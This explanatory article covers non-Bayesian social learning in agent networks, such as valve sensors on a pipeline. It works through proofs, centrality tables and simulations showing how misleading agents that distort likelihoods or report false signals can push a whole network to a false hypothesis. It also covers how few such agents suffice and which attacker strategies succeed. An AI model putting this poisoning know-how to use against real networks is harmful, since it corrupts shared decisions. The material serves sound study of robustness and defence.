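# How agents that inject misleading data can steer a learning network toward a false hypothesis

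## How does a network of agents learn which hypothesis is true?

In economics and engineering, social learning is the process by which agents in a network answer a question together when none of them can see the answer directly. Each agent makes noisy observations, receives its neighbours' current opinions, and combines both into a new opinion. The agents can be people, sensors, robots or computer programs. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) mentions consumers judging a product, investors valuing an asset, sensor networks and decentralised machine learning.

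Agents usually share their beliefs rather than their raw data, and combine these beliefs by averaging. If all agents are honest, then under mild conditions every agent becomes certain of the truth, even those whose own observations carry no information. But averaging spreads false evidence as readily as true evidence, so a minority that keeps injecting false evidence can make every agent certain of a false hypothesis. The mechanism is easiest to see from the mathematics of the honest case.

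### Observations and beliefs

Suppose three sensors on a pipeline, A, B and C, are estimating whether a valve is open or shut. These two states are the hypotheses, and exactly one is true. In every round, each sensor takes a private reading, "open" or "shut", which is correct with probability p, independently of all other readings. The likelihood of a reading is the probability a sensor assigns to it if a given hypothesis is true. With p = 0.8, the reading "open" has likelihood 0.8 if the valve is open and 0.2 if it is shut. A sensor's belief is the pair of probabilities it currently assigns to the two hypotheses. All three sensors start by assigning 0.5 to each hypothesis.

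Agents average their neighbours' beliefs because combining them with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence, is impractical in a large network. A neighbour's belief mixes its own readings with beliefs it received from others, which already reflect the agent's own earlier messages. To separate new information from old, an agent would need a map of the whole network, everyone's likelihoods and a full record of past messages. *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) notes that the fully Bayesian calculation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays practical as networks grow. Averaging avoids this calculation by using neighbours' latest beliefs without accounting for how they were formed.

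### One round of learning

A round has two steps. In the first, agent k applies Bayes' rule to its own reading zₖ. If its belief in hypothesis θ was μₖ(θ) and the likelihood of the reading is Lₖ(zₖ | θ), its intermediate belief is

ψₖ(θ) ∝ Lₖ(zₖ | θ) · μₖ(θ)

where ∝ means "rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one". Suppose that in the first round A and B read "open" and C reads "shut", all with p = 0.8. Their intermediate beliefs that the valve is open are then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2.

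In the second step each agent averages the intermediate beliefs of its neighbours with its own. The combination weight aⱼₖ is the share of attention that agent k gives to agent j, and an agent's weights sum to one. Linear averaging takes the weighted mean of the probabilities:

μₖ(θ) = Σⱼ aⱼₖ · ψⱼ(θ)

Geometric averaging takes the weighted mean of their logarithms and rescales:

μₖ(θ) ∝ exp( Σⱼ aⱼₖ · ln ψⱼ(θ) )

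If C gives weight 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself, its belief that the valve is open becomes 0.44 under the linear rule and 0.43 under the geometric one. The rules differ much more when an agent is nearly certain. If A's belief were 0.999 instead of 0.8, C would move to 0.52 under linear averaging and 0.87 under geometric averaging. Under the geometric rule, one agent's belief of exactly zero in a hypothesis makes the combined belief zero, because the beliefs are multiplied. The models therefore require every agent to start with some belief in every hypothesis. Linear averaging has the opposite weakness. C's belief in a false hypothesis cannot drop below 0.4 times A's, however strong C's own data are, so one doubtful neighbour limits how certain the others can become.

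Most of the theory uses geometric averaging, and the reason is mathematical convenience as much as performance. Call the two hypotheses θ₁ and θ₂ and define the log-belief ratio λₖ = ln( μₖ(θ₁) / μₖ(θ₂) ). It is zero when agent k is undecided, positive when k leans to θ₁ and negative when k leans to θ₂. Bayes' rule simply adds the log-likelihood ratio of the new reading, xₖ = ln( Lₖ(zₖ | θ₁) / Lₖ(zₖ | θ₂) ), which for a sensor with p = 0.8 is either +1.39 or −1.39. The rescaling factors are the same for both hypotheses, so they cancel. One whole round, number t, is then

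λₖ(t) = Σⱼ aⱼₖ · [ λⱼ(t−1) + xⱼ(t) ]

This recursion is linear, with no products or rescaling left in it. Each agent's current log-belief ratio contains every log-likelihood ratio that any agent has ever contributed, as a separate term multiplied by a number that depends only on the combination weights. Linear averaging doesn't give this form, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. The recursion also doesn't test whether xⱼ came from a real reading.

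### Centrality and the evidence rate

How large do those multipliers become? Let the three sensors use the following weights.

| Agent doing the averaging | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

After one averaging step, a single reading by A counts in C's log-belief ratio with a multiplier of 0.40. A round later the multiplier is 0.56, because C has taken in the reading again from A and from its own previous belief. It then rises to 0.62 and settles at 0.67. The reading's multiplier also settles at 0.67 in A's and B's log-belief ratios. This common limit is A's centrality, its long-run share of influence over everyone's beliefs.

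Nobody has to follow readings around to find it. The centralities uⱼ solve

uⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ · uₖ

and sum to one, so an agent is central if central agents give it weight. In the language of matrices they form the leading, or Perron, eigenvector of the matrix of combination weights. For A the equation is u_A = 0.8·u_A + 0.4·u_B + 0.4·u_C. Since u_B + u_C = 1 − u_A, this reduces to 0.6·u_A = 0.4, and u_A = 2/3. For B it is u_B = 0.1·u_A + 0.6·u_B, which gives 1/6, and C has the same. B and C each give A only 40 per cent of their attention, yet A ends up with two thirds of the influence, because A gives so little attention back.

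The other ingredient is how much an agent's data are worth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two probability distributions are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / Q(z) )

where the sum runs over all possible readings z. If P describes the readings under the true hypothesis and Q the readings under a false one, D is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth that one reading supplies. This is an honest agent's evidence rate. For the valve sensor it comes to

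p · ln( p/(1−p) ) + (1−p) · ln( (1−p)/p ) = (2p−1) · ln( p/(1−p) )

measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The rate is 0.83 nats at p = 0.8 and 1.76 at p = 0.9. Lower down it falls off quickly: a committee example by Oukaci and colleagues has members whose signals are right with probability 0.7 and 0.55, worth 0.339 and 0.020 nats. On average, then, one reading from a sensor that is right nine times in ten is worth nearly ninety from a sensor that is right 55 times in a hundred. A coin flip is worth nothing.

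An honest agent's evidence rate is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Its data may favor a false hypothesis for a while by chance, but cannot push the network away from the truth on average. A misleading agent's evidence rate can be negative, and if it is negative enough and the agent is central enough in the network, its data can outweigh the honest data.

### What honest agents achieve

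Multiply each agent's evidence rate by its centrality, add up, and the result is the speed at which everybody learns. Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, proved this for geometric averaging. With probability one, every agent's belief in the true hypothesis tends to one, and its belief in a false hypothesis θ shrinks exponentially at the rate

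Σₖ uₖ · Dₖ(θ)

where Dₖ(θ) is agent k's evidence rate against θ. The rate is the same for all agents, well informed or not. The theorem needs three conditions. The network must be strongly connected, so that information from any agent can reach any other, directly or through intermediaries. For every pair of hypotheses at least one agent must have data that tell them apart. And all starting beliefs must be above zero.

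Suppose sensor A has p = 0.8, B has p = 0.9, and C is broken, so its readings are coin flips. The network's rate is (2/3)·0.83 + (1/6)·1.76 + 0, or about 0.85 nats per round. C's belief in the false state falls by more than half each round on average, as do A's and B's. If A and C swap hardware, the sensors' total information stays the same, but the rate drops to 0.43 because the broken hardware is now in the central position.

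No agent needs to be able to identify the true hypothesis alone. Lalitha and colleagues illustrate this with four hypotheses arranged in a two-by-two grid and two agents, one whose data reveal only the column of the true hypothesis and one whose data reveal only the row. Both find the right cell if each gives some weight to the other, but both fail if the first gives the second no weight. The first then stays split evenly between the two cells of the correct column. The second gives half its weight to the first, so it loses half of its accumulated evidence about the row every round, and its belief keeps shifting between the same two cells. The network must therefore be strongly connected, and agents that stop taking in what others send can break that connectivity.

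### Where the model comes from

The averaging step is older than the rest. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of one another's. DeGroot's agents receive no new data, so the group can only reach a mixture of its starting opinions, which will be wrong if influential members start out wrong.

*Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) adds a steady flow of private observations to DeGroot's rule. In each round, an agent takes a linear average of its own Bayesian update and its neighbours' beliefs from the previous round. If the observations carry no information, the rule reduces to DeGroot's. If they are informative, every agent learns the truth, provided that the network is strongly connected, every agent gives some weight to its own update, at least one agent starts with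 a positive belief in the truth, and for each false hypothesis, at least one agent's observations can distinguish it from the truth. This holds even if the most persuasive agents are the worst informed, because new data eventually outweigh early opinions. However, the result does not cover agents that mislead others by adding false information in every round.

Lalitha and colleagues then replaced the linear average with a geometric one and found the exact rate given above. The best possible guarantee on the linear rule's speed was strictly lower, since earlier work had capped it at a fraction of the corresponding centrality-weighted rate.

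Both rules might look like arbitrary choices. Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, derived them from assumptions about behaviour. Their main assumption is imperfect recall, the habit of treating neighbours' current beliefs as a sufficient summary of everything those neighbours know. Add that the names of the hypotheses make no difference and that an agent's belief in a hypothesis rises when a neighbour's does. If the relative odds of two hypotheses may depend only on the neighbours' relative odds for those two, the agent must average geometrically. If instead the belief in a hypothesis may depend only on the neighbours' beliefs in that same hypothesis, the agent must average linearly. (The argument needs at least three hypotheses; with two, the last two conditions have no force.)

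Their work also shows that even an honest network can fail if the combination weights in the recursion don't sum to one. If they sum to more than one, each round amplifies what the agents already believe, early readings outweigh later ones, and with positive probability the whole network becomes certain of a false hypothesis. If they sum to less than one, old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives and no agent ever becomes sure. As long as the weights sum to one, the exact rule can vary. Oukaci and colleagues proved that every agent still learns the truth when different agents average in different ways (linear, geometric, harmonic and anything in between) and change their method over time on a fixed schedule, provided their attention to neighbours does not fade too quickly.

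### What averaging loses

The natural standard of comparison is a central office that collects every reading from every agent and applies Bayes' rule once. Averaging makes agents underconfident by comparison. With three sensors at p = 0.8, the office's log-belief ratio grows by 2.5 nats a round, while the averaging agents' ratios grow by 0.83 because their centralities sum to one. This alone does not reduce accuracy, because an agent picks the hypothesis it believes more, and dividing a log-belief ratio by three does not change its sign.

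How fast beliefs change is a poor measure of how well agents decide. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple example. If we raise every belief to the same power greater than one and rescale, false hypotheses lose belief faster, but no decision changes. If speed were the only measure, the best network would give all the centrality to its best-informed agent and ignore everyone else's data. We can use the centrality-weighted sum to predict which hypothesis the network will settle on, but not how often an agent will be wrong after, say, fifty rounds.

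So Scala and colleagues compare error probabilities instead. When all agents have equal centrality and independent data, geometric averaging lets errors die out at the same exponential rate as in the central office, but a constant factor separates the two for good. In a Gaussian example with ten agents, that factor ranges from about 1.04 for the best-placed agent to 1.47 for the worst-placed. Unequal centralities do more damage, because they make the agents count some evidence too heavily and some too lightly, and then even the exponential rate is generally worse. Starting beliefs matter too. Averaging divides the evidence by the number of agents but leaves the starting belief at full strength, so in the same network, when one hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.65 and every agent correctly started from it, errors were about ten times as frequent as in the central office. (The cure is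 to start the agents from a flattened version of the prior, which is odd advice but follows from the algebra.)

Linear averaging did markedly worse than geometric averaging in their simulations. So did a rule in which agents pass on the lowest belief in their neighbourhood, even though it makes false hypotheses lose belief faster. This second result is a reason to be wary of a conjecture by Oukaci and colleagues that networks should use harmonic averaging with slowly fading attention. They base the conjecture on how fast false hypotheses lose belief, and the speed they find for the harmonic rule matches that of the lowest-belief rule.

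*A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) proved that no procedure can close the gap with the central office. Readings take time to cross the network, so every agent always decides without the most recent readings from far away. The agents never catch up because the central office keeps collecting data in the meantime. For equally informed agents, the delay equals the average distance to the others, counted as the number of links beyond the first. On a one-way ring of K agents it is (K−1)(K−2)/2K rounds, or 11 rounds for 25 agents. If each reading provides 0.05 nats of information, the paper's formula makes the lowest possible error probability on that 25-agent ring about 30 times the central office's, though the paper describes the gap in its plotted curves as about two orders of magnitude. By the paper's approximation, the delay is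 less than two rounds in a random network of 50 agents with about four links each, compared with more than 23 on a ring of 50.

Ordinary averaging falls short even of this limit, because an agent receives the same reading along several paths and counts it each time. Carpentiero and colleagues describe a procedure that does reach the limit, in which agents forward the likelihoods of individual readings, each labelled with the agent it came from. Averaging needs less memory and communication because it discards these labels, but an agent that averages can no longer tell whose readings went into a neighbour's belief.

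### Kinds of misleading agent

Misleading agents differ in how much of the learning procedure they follow. An agent that fabricates evidence may follow every step except the Bayesian update, where it uses false likelihoods. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021) study such agents, which blend in with the honest ones and do not know the truth themselves. An agent may also mislead with real observations, by passing on only a selection of them or by misinterpreting them, and it may do so without intending harm. A stubborn agent broadcasts a fixed view and ignores what others send. A Byzantine agent may deviate from the procedure in any way, including by telling different neighbours different things.

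## How much misleading data does it take to turn the whole network?

Take first the agents that follow every step of the procedure but interpret their readings with false likelihoods. Ntemos and colleagues worked out how much of their evidence a network can absorb when there are two hypotheses and everyone averages geometrically. Every agent becomes certain of the false hypothesis if

Σ uₖ · Fₖ over the misleading agents > Σ uₖ · Dₖ over the honest agents

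and every agent becomes certain of the truth if the inequality runs the other way. Here uₖ is agent k's centrality and Dₖ is an honest agent's evidence rate. Fₖ is the false evidence that a misleading agent supplies per round:

Fₖ = average of ln( L̂ₖ(z | false hypothesis) / L̂ₖ(z | true hypothesis) )

where L̂ₖ is the likelihood function the agent uses in place of the correct one, and the average runs over the readings it really receives. So Fₖ is just the agent's evidence rate with the sign reversed. The intentions of the agent don't enter into it. As Ntemos and colleagues point out, the model also covers an agent that follows the whole procedure in good faith after somebody has tampered with its likelihoods.

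### The proof

Let θ₁ be the true hypothesis, so that a positive log-belief ratio λₖ means that agent k leans towards the truth. The recursion for one round was

λₖ(t) = Σⱼ aⱼₖ · [ λⱼ(t−1) + xⱼ(t) ]

where xⱼ(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of agent j's latest reading. A misleading agent changes its own x and nothing else.

The λⱼ(t−1) on the right obeys the same recursion, so we can substitute for it, and keep substituting until we reach the starting beliefs. Write W for the matrix with aⱼₖ in row j and column k. The result is

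λₖ(t) = Σⱼ [Wᵗ]ⱼₖ · λⱼ(0) + Σₛ Σⱼ [Wᵗ⁻ˢ⁺¹]ⱼₖ · xⱼ(s)

with s running over all rounds from 1 to t. The entry [Wᵐ]ⱼₖ is the multiplier on one of agent j's readings in agent k's log-belief ratio after m averaging steps. For the valve sensors, the multipliers 0.40, 0.56 and 0.62 on A's readings in C's ratio are entries of W, W² and W³.

As m grows, every entry in row j of Wᵐ approaches uⱼ, agent j's centrality, and the gap shrinks geometrically. For sensor A's readings, the gap shrinks by 60 per cent each round, so it is negligible after ten rounds.

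Now divide the whole expression by t and let t grow. The starting beliefs contribute a bounded amount, which vanishes when divided by t. In the sum over readings, replace each multiplier by its limit uⱼ. This introduces an error, but a harmless one: all but the most recent readings already have multipliers very close to uⱼ, and the recent ones fill only a fixed number of rounds, which count for less and less as t grows. What remains is uⱼ times the average of agent j's x over all rounds so far. By the strong law of large numbers, that average tends to its expected value with probability one. The expected value is Dⱼ for an honest agent and −Fⱼ for a misleading one. Therefore

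λₖ(t) / t → Σ uⱼ · Dⱼ over the honest agents − Σ uⱼ · Fⱼ over the misleading agents

for every agent k. If the right-hand side is positive, λₖ grows without limit and k's belief in the truth tends to one. If it is negative, λₖ falls without limit and the belief tends to zero. If the two sums are exactly equal the theorem doesn't apply, and the log-belief ratio wanders with no drift in either direction.

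The assumptions behind this mostly rule out infinities. Honest agents' evidence rates must be finite. If some reading could occur only when the valve is open, the first honest sensor to see it would drop its belief in "shut" to zero. Geometric averaging would carry that zero to every other agent, and no false evidence could undo it. Similarly, misleading agents' false likelihoods must never go below a floor, some small positive number ε. Without this floor, one misleading agent could rule out the truth for the whole network in a single round. Starting beliefs must be positive so that no hypothesis is permanently ruled out at the outset.

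The network must also be strongly connected, and at least one agent must give itself some weight. The second condition stops the multipliers from cycling. For example, two agents that gave all their weight to each other would swap log-belief ratios forever, and the multiplier on a reading would alternate between 0 and 1. Strong connectivity makes the limiting multipliers the same for every recipient. Without it, the agents may not reach a common outcome. *Social Learning*, a textbook by Matta, Bordignon and Sayed (2025), describes a "mind control" mechanism in weakly connected networks, which divide into influencers and influenced agents.

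Finally, readings must be independent from one round to the next and keep the same distribution, but they don't have to be independent across agents. If the same vibration disturbs all the sensors on a pipeline in the same round, learning becomes more erratic, but the averages and the threshold don't change.

### Why everyone ends up with the same answer

The limit in the proof is the same for every agent k, so all the log-belief ratios eventually move in the same direction at the same speed. Differences between agents become small relative to this common growth.

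An honest agent with excellent data cannot hold out against its neighbours, because in the long run its readings have the same multiplier in its own belief as in every other agent's. Sensor B's readings, for example, have a multiplier of 1/6 everywhere, including in B. The misleading agents average like everybody else, so they end up as certain of the false hypothesis as the agents they misled, or certain of the truth if their attempt fails.

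More time doesn't help the honest agents, because false evidence accumulates too. A head start doesn't help them either. Suppose all agents have sensors with p = 0.8 and are honest for 1,000 rounds, and then agents with half the total centrality begin to invent a false reading in every round. The log-belief ratio grows by 0.83 nats a round during the honest period and then falls by 0.28 a round, so the head start is gone after about 3,000 more rounds. Matta and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of traditional social learning, in which agents with a long record of evidence respond slowly when circumstances change.

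The common outcome depends on that long memory. Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed (2024), in *Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning*, study agents that gradually discount old evidence, using the update

ψₖ(θ) ∝ Lₖ(zₖ | θ)^δ · μₖ(θ)^(1−δ)

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of the new reading. (Their main subject is how to identify the misleading agents from the beliefs they share.) They cite earlier work showing that the whole network converges to one answer as δ approaches zero, while a larger δ lets agents respond to local data.

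Suppose all three valve sensors have p = 0.8 and the weights given earlier, and sensor A receives data from the false state. Without discounting, A's two thirds of the centrality is enough to lead all three sensors to the false hypothesis. With δ = 0.5, the average log-belief ratio just before the averaging step settles at −0.62 for A but at +0.42 for B and C, so B and C lean towards the truth. They do so only if δ exceeds 1/6; at δ = 0.1, all three lean towards the false hypothesis. Even a ratio of +0.42 corresponds to a belief of only 0.60 in the truth, and it never improves, because discounting removes old evidence as fast as B and C collect new evidence.

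With more than two hypotheses, all agents still settle on the same one. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) shows this for agents whose likelihoods may be wrong for any reason. Each hypothesis has a total misfit, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings an agent actually gets and those its likelihoods predict, summed over all agents and weighted by centrality. Every agent becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smallest total, exponentially fast and whatever the starting beliefs, even if that hypothesis fits nobody's data well. Misleading agents who want to promote a particular false hypothesis must therefore give it a smaller total than the truth and every other false hypothesis. If two hypotheses tie for the smallest total, the result doesn't determine how beliefs divide between them.

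### How much centrality the misleading agents need

Suppose that all agents, honest and misleading, have valve sensors that are right with probability p. Let U be the misleading agents' total centrality, so that the honest agents have 1 − U, and let every misleading agent supply the same false evidence F per round. The network goes to the false hypothesis when U · F > (1 − U) · D, which rearranges to

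U > D / (D + F)

The value of F depends on how the agents falsify.

The mildest case is an agent whose data simply come from the false state, as in the model of Shumovskaia and colleagues. A sensor wired backwards would do the same. It shows "shut" 80 per cent of the time when the valve is open, and the agent interprets these readings with the correct likelihoods. Each such agent pushes towards the false hypothesis exactly as hard as an honest agent pushes towards the truth, so F = D and the threshold is 0.50. The quality of the sensors cancels out. (This relies on the symmetry of the sensor. If one reading has probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.55 under the second, the threshold is 0.46 when the first hypothesis is true and 0.54 when the second is.)

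An agent that reports the false signal in every round does more damage. At p = 0.8, its F is the full 1.39 nats of a single reading, compared with an honest evidence rate of 0.83. The threshold share of centrality is therefore 0.83 / (0.83 + 1.39) = 0.375, or in general (2p − 1)/2p. If misleading agents hold 37 per cent of the centrality, the network moves toward the truth by 0.011 nats a round, and at 38 per cent it moves toward the false hypothesis at the same rate. In both cases all agents eventually become certain of the hypothesis they are moving toward, but it takes a long time.

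False likelihoods are more powerful still, because they let an agent exaggerate the strength of a reading. With a floor of ε, the largest log-likelihood ratio a binary reading can carry is

c = ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

For ε = 0.005 this is 5.29 nats, nearly four times the value of a genuine reading at p = 0.8. An agent that doesn't know the truth has to take its direction from its own readings, which point the right way only a fraction p of the time. Its average false evidence is therefore (2p − 1) · c, or 3.18 nats a round. The factor 2p − 1 appears in the honest agents' rate as well, so it cancels, and the threshold becomes

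U > ln( p/(1−p) ) / [ ln( p/(1−p) ) + c ]

At p = 0.8 this is 1.39 / (1.39 + 5.29), or about 0.21. At p = 0.9 it rises to 0.29.

| How the misleading agents falsify | p = 0.55 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their data come from the false state | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| They report the false signal every round | 0.091 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| They distort likelihoods, floor 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.208 | 0.293 |
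| They distort likelihoods, floor 0.00001 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.160 |

Each entry is the total centrality that the misleading agents must exceed for the network to settle on the false hypothesis. In a network of 100 equally central agents with p = 0.8, misleading the network would take 51 backward sensors or 38 agents reporting the false signal, but only 21 agents distorting likelihoods with the higher floor, or 11 with the lower one.

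A network is very easy to mislead when its honest data are poor. At p = 0.55, a genuine reading carries only 0.20 nats of evidence, while an exaggerated one can still carry 5.29, so misleading agents need less than 4 per cent of the centrality to turn the network. Improving every agent's sensors from p = 0.8 to p = 0.9 more than doubles the honest agents' evidence rate but raises the threshold only from 0.21 to 0.29, because the misleading agents also use the better sensors to push in the wrong direction more consistently. If only the honest agents received the upgrade, the threshold would be 0.36.

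### Headcount and the cap on evidence

Lowering the floor lets fewer agents mislead the network. Suppose B, with a centrality of 1/6, is the misleading one of the three valve sensors at p = 0.8. The honest sensors together have five times B's centrality, so each of B's readings has to outweigh five genuine ones. A genuine reading multiplies the odds by 4, so B must multiply them by more than 4⁵ = 1,024. B fails with a floor of 0.005, which permits a factor of 199, and succeeds with any floor below 1/1,025.

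The threshold goes to zero as the floor does, but slowly, because c grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. At p = 0.8, a single misleading agent among 100 equally central ones would need a floor of about 10⁻⁶⁰ to turn the network. That probability is unrealistically small for an everyday sensor reading, though ordinary computer arithmetic can represent it.

For a given set of honest agents, the outcome depends on the misleading agents' centrality multiplied by the evidence each of them contributes. Doubling how strongly each misleading agent exaggerates therefore has the same effect as doubling their centrality. Limiting the evidence any agent can contribute in one round protects a network as much as limiting the number of misleading agents. Without a limit on evidence, a rule such as "fewer than a third are dishonest" can't guarantee that the network will resist them.

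Under a cap of c, a misleading agent does the most damage by contributing the full c against the truth in every round, which puts the threshold at D / (D + c). To do this, the agent must have chosen its target hypothesis in advance, and that target must be false. With c = 5.29 and p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.14, lower than the 0.21 for agents that have to follow their readings. Tightening the cap to 1.39, the strength of a genuine reading, raises the threshold to 0.375. Lowering the cap further doesn't help in this example, because it weakens honest and false readings by the same proportion and only slows learning.

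The theorem assumes that misleading agents respect the floor, but the averaging procedure doesn't enforce it. Neighbours see only the sender's belief, so they can't directly check how much its last reading contributed. A reliable cap on that contribution would have to be applied somewhere the misleading agents can't change it.

### If agents share their likelihoods as well

So far the honest agents have kept their own, correct likelihoods. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides ask what happens if agents also tell one another how they interpret readings. In their model, each agent takes a geometric average of its neighbours' likelihoods in every round, using a second set of combination weights that may differ from the weights on beliefs. It then applies the averaged likelihoods to its own data. No agent checks the likelihoods against its readings. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that the whole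 network converges to one common set of likelihoods, in which each agent's original likelihoods are weighted in proportion to its centrality in this second network. If all agents also receive data from the same distribution, centrality in the belief network no longer affects the outcome.

This opens another way to mislead the valve sensors. If the honest agents have p = 0.8 and the misleading agents distort their likelihoods with a floor of 0.005, the common likelihoods reverse once the misleading agents hold more than 1.39 / (1.39 + 5.29), or about 21 per cent, of the centrality in the second network. This threshold is the same as before, but above it honest agents now begin to read "open" as evidence for "shut", and their own correct data drive them to the false hypothesis. Misleading agents can achieve this even with hardly any centrality in the belief network.

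Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides find that sharing likelihoods can never improve on sharing beliefs alone when every agent starts with a correct understanding of its own data under the true hypothesis. Sharing likelihoods can help when some agents misread their data and an accurate reading dominates the second network.

### Simulations with fifteen agents

Ntemos and colleagues simulated a randomly generated network of eleven honest and four misleading agents. All had the same binary sensor, and each gave equal weight to all of its neighbours. The misleading agents distorted their likelihoods with a floor of 0.005, without knowing the truth or anything about the other agents. At p = 0.8, all fifteen agents had settled on the false hypothesis by round 100. At p = 0.9, all fifteen settled on the truth, but the misleading agents still succeeded in a star network with one of them at its centre.

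These results fit the thresholds in the table. Four agents out of fifteen are 27 per cent of the network. If their share of the centrality was also about 27 per cent, it was above the 21 per cent they needed at p = 0.8 and below the 29 per cent they needed at p = 0.9.

Ntemos and colleagues then varied the conditions more finely, changing p from just above 0.5 to just below 1 in one series of runs and the misleading agents' total centrality in another. In both series, the agents' average final belief jumped sharply from the false hypothesis to the truth at the values of p and total centrality for which the two sides of the theorem are equal.

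The jump is sharp only because the agents had enough time. Suppose the four misleading agents had exactly 4/15 of the centrality and all readings were independent. At p = 0.9, the log-belief ratio would then drift towards the truth by about 0.16 nats a round, while chance would typically move it by about 0.5 nats a round. After four rounds, the drift would total about 0.6 nats and the noise about 1.0, so a network that will eventually find the truth could easily still favour the false hypothesis. After 100 rounds, the drift would total about 16 nats and the noise about 5. An observer who stopped early could therefore misjudge whether an attack had worked, especially near the threshold, where the drift is smallest.

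The simulated agents follow the model's rules exactly, so the agreement with theory confirms the algebra and shows that 100 rounds were enough in these cases. It is not evidence that real sensors or people behave like the agents in the model.

### What misleading agents need to know

An agent that always promotes "shut" needs no knowledge. It misleads the network if the valve is open, but helps it learn the truth faster if the valve is shut. Ntemos and colleagues give their misleading agents a harder task, to lead the network to the wrong answer whichever state is true.

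Misleading agents can steer the network to the false hypothesis in both states only if at least one of them has informative data. If none does, their readings follow the same distribution whether the valve is open or shut. Their average contribution to the log-belief ratio of "open" against "shut" is then the same in both states, whatever false likelihoods they choose. If it pushes the network towards "shut" when the valve is open, it also pushes towards "shut" when the valve is shut, which is then the truth. To mislead in both states, the agents have to vary their message with the state, and they need informative readings to do that.

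Ntemos and colleagues proved that one misleading agent with informative data can always find false likelihoods that mislead the network in both states, provided that the floor is low enough. To find them, the agent needs to know the honest agents' total evidence rate, weighted by centrality, in each state. The size of the network and the agent's own centrality determine how low the floor has to be, but they don't make the task impossible. If there are several misleading agents, only one needs informative data, and those with uninformative data don't need to change their likelihoods.

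Ntemos and colleagues describe the two evidence rates as the minimum that an agent ignorant of the truth must know. They concede that this is usually unrealistic, since calculating the rates requires knowledge of the network and of every honest agent's sensor. They later show that agents who know nothing about the rest of the network can instead choose the likelihoods that do the most harm on average over the two states, treating both as equally probable. With a low enough floor, this succeeds in both states if the agents' data have a structure that Ntemos and colleagues call separable.

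Some possible readings are more probable under the first hypothesis, and others are more probable under the second. The data are separable if readings of the first kind turn up more than half the time when the first hypothesis is true and less than half the time when the second is. The valve sensor always meets this condition, because most of its readings are "open" when the valve is open and "shut" when it is shut.

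A sensor can be informative without being separable. In one simulated example, one of the two possible readings has probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.55 under the second. This reading is evidence for the first hypothesis, but it is the more common one under both. An agent that treats it as strong evidence for the second hypothesis will mislead its neighbours when the first is true. When the second is true, the agent still sees this reading 55 per cent of the time and, on balance, pushes the network towards the truth.

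The simulations were consistent with this. With a floor of 0.00001 and these non-separable data, the agents that knew nothing about the network misled it in only one of the two states, even though the honest agents' data were weak. Those data provided about 0.14 nats a round under the first hypothesis and 0.16 under the second. Agents that knew the honest agents' evidence rates misled the network in both states. With the valve-type sensor at p = 0.9, both strategies worked in both states. The agents without knowledge of the network now succeeded where they had failed before because the lower floor reduces the centrality they need from 29 to 16 per cent.

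In the same runs, Ntemos and colleagues tried misleading agents that picked their false likelihoods at random, and these agents failed in every case. A random distortion is as likely to favour the truth as the false hypothesis, so the errors of different agents tend to cancel, and any remaining error has to outweigh the honest agents' steady evidence.

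## How much does an agent's position in the network matter?

The threshold includes each agent's centrality because an agent's readings are eventually multiplied by its centrality in everyone's log-belief ratio. A star network shows how uneven these multipliers can be. In a star of fifteen agents, one sits at the centre and exchanges beliefs with the other fourteen, who have no links to one another. Each agent gives equal weight to itself and to every neighbour, so the centre gives each agent a weight of 1/15, while an outer agent gives itself and the centre a weight of 1/2 each.

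After one averaging step, a reading by the centre has a multiplier of 1/2 in every outer agent's log-belief ratio. An outer agent's reading has a multiplier of 1/15 in the centre's ratio and zero in those of the other thirteen outer agents, which it reaches a round later, through the centre, with a multiplier of 1/30. In the long run, the multiplier settles at 0.35 for the centre's readings and 0.05 for an outer agent's. A false reading from the centre therefore does as much damage as the same false reading from seven or eight outer agents.

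### Counting links

There is a shortcut to these figures when links run both ways and every agent weights its neighbours equally. Let nₖ be the number of agent k's neighbours, counting k itself. Then

uₖ = nₖ / Σⱼ nⱼ

If N is the sum in the denominator, a neighbour j has centrality nⱼ/N. It gives k a share 1/nⱼ of its attention, so it contributes 1/N to k's centrality. Agent k receives 1/N from each of nₖ agents, for a total of nₖ/N. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) uses the same formula for people who average their neighbours' opinions.

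In the star, N is 15 + 14 × 2 = 43. The centre has 15/43 of the total centrality and each outer agent has 2/43. The same calculation for other networks of 15 agents shows how much centrality four misleading agents can gain or lose by their position.

| Network of 15 agents | Most central agent | Four agents, best placed | Four agents, worst placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
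| Ring | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Line | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.233 |
| Star | 0.349 | 0.488 | 0.186 |
| Two linked hubs, both linked to all the rest | 0.217 | 0.522 | 0.174 |

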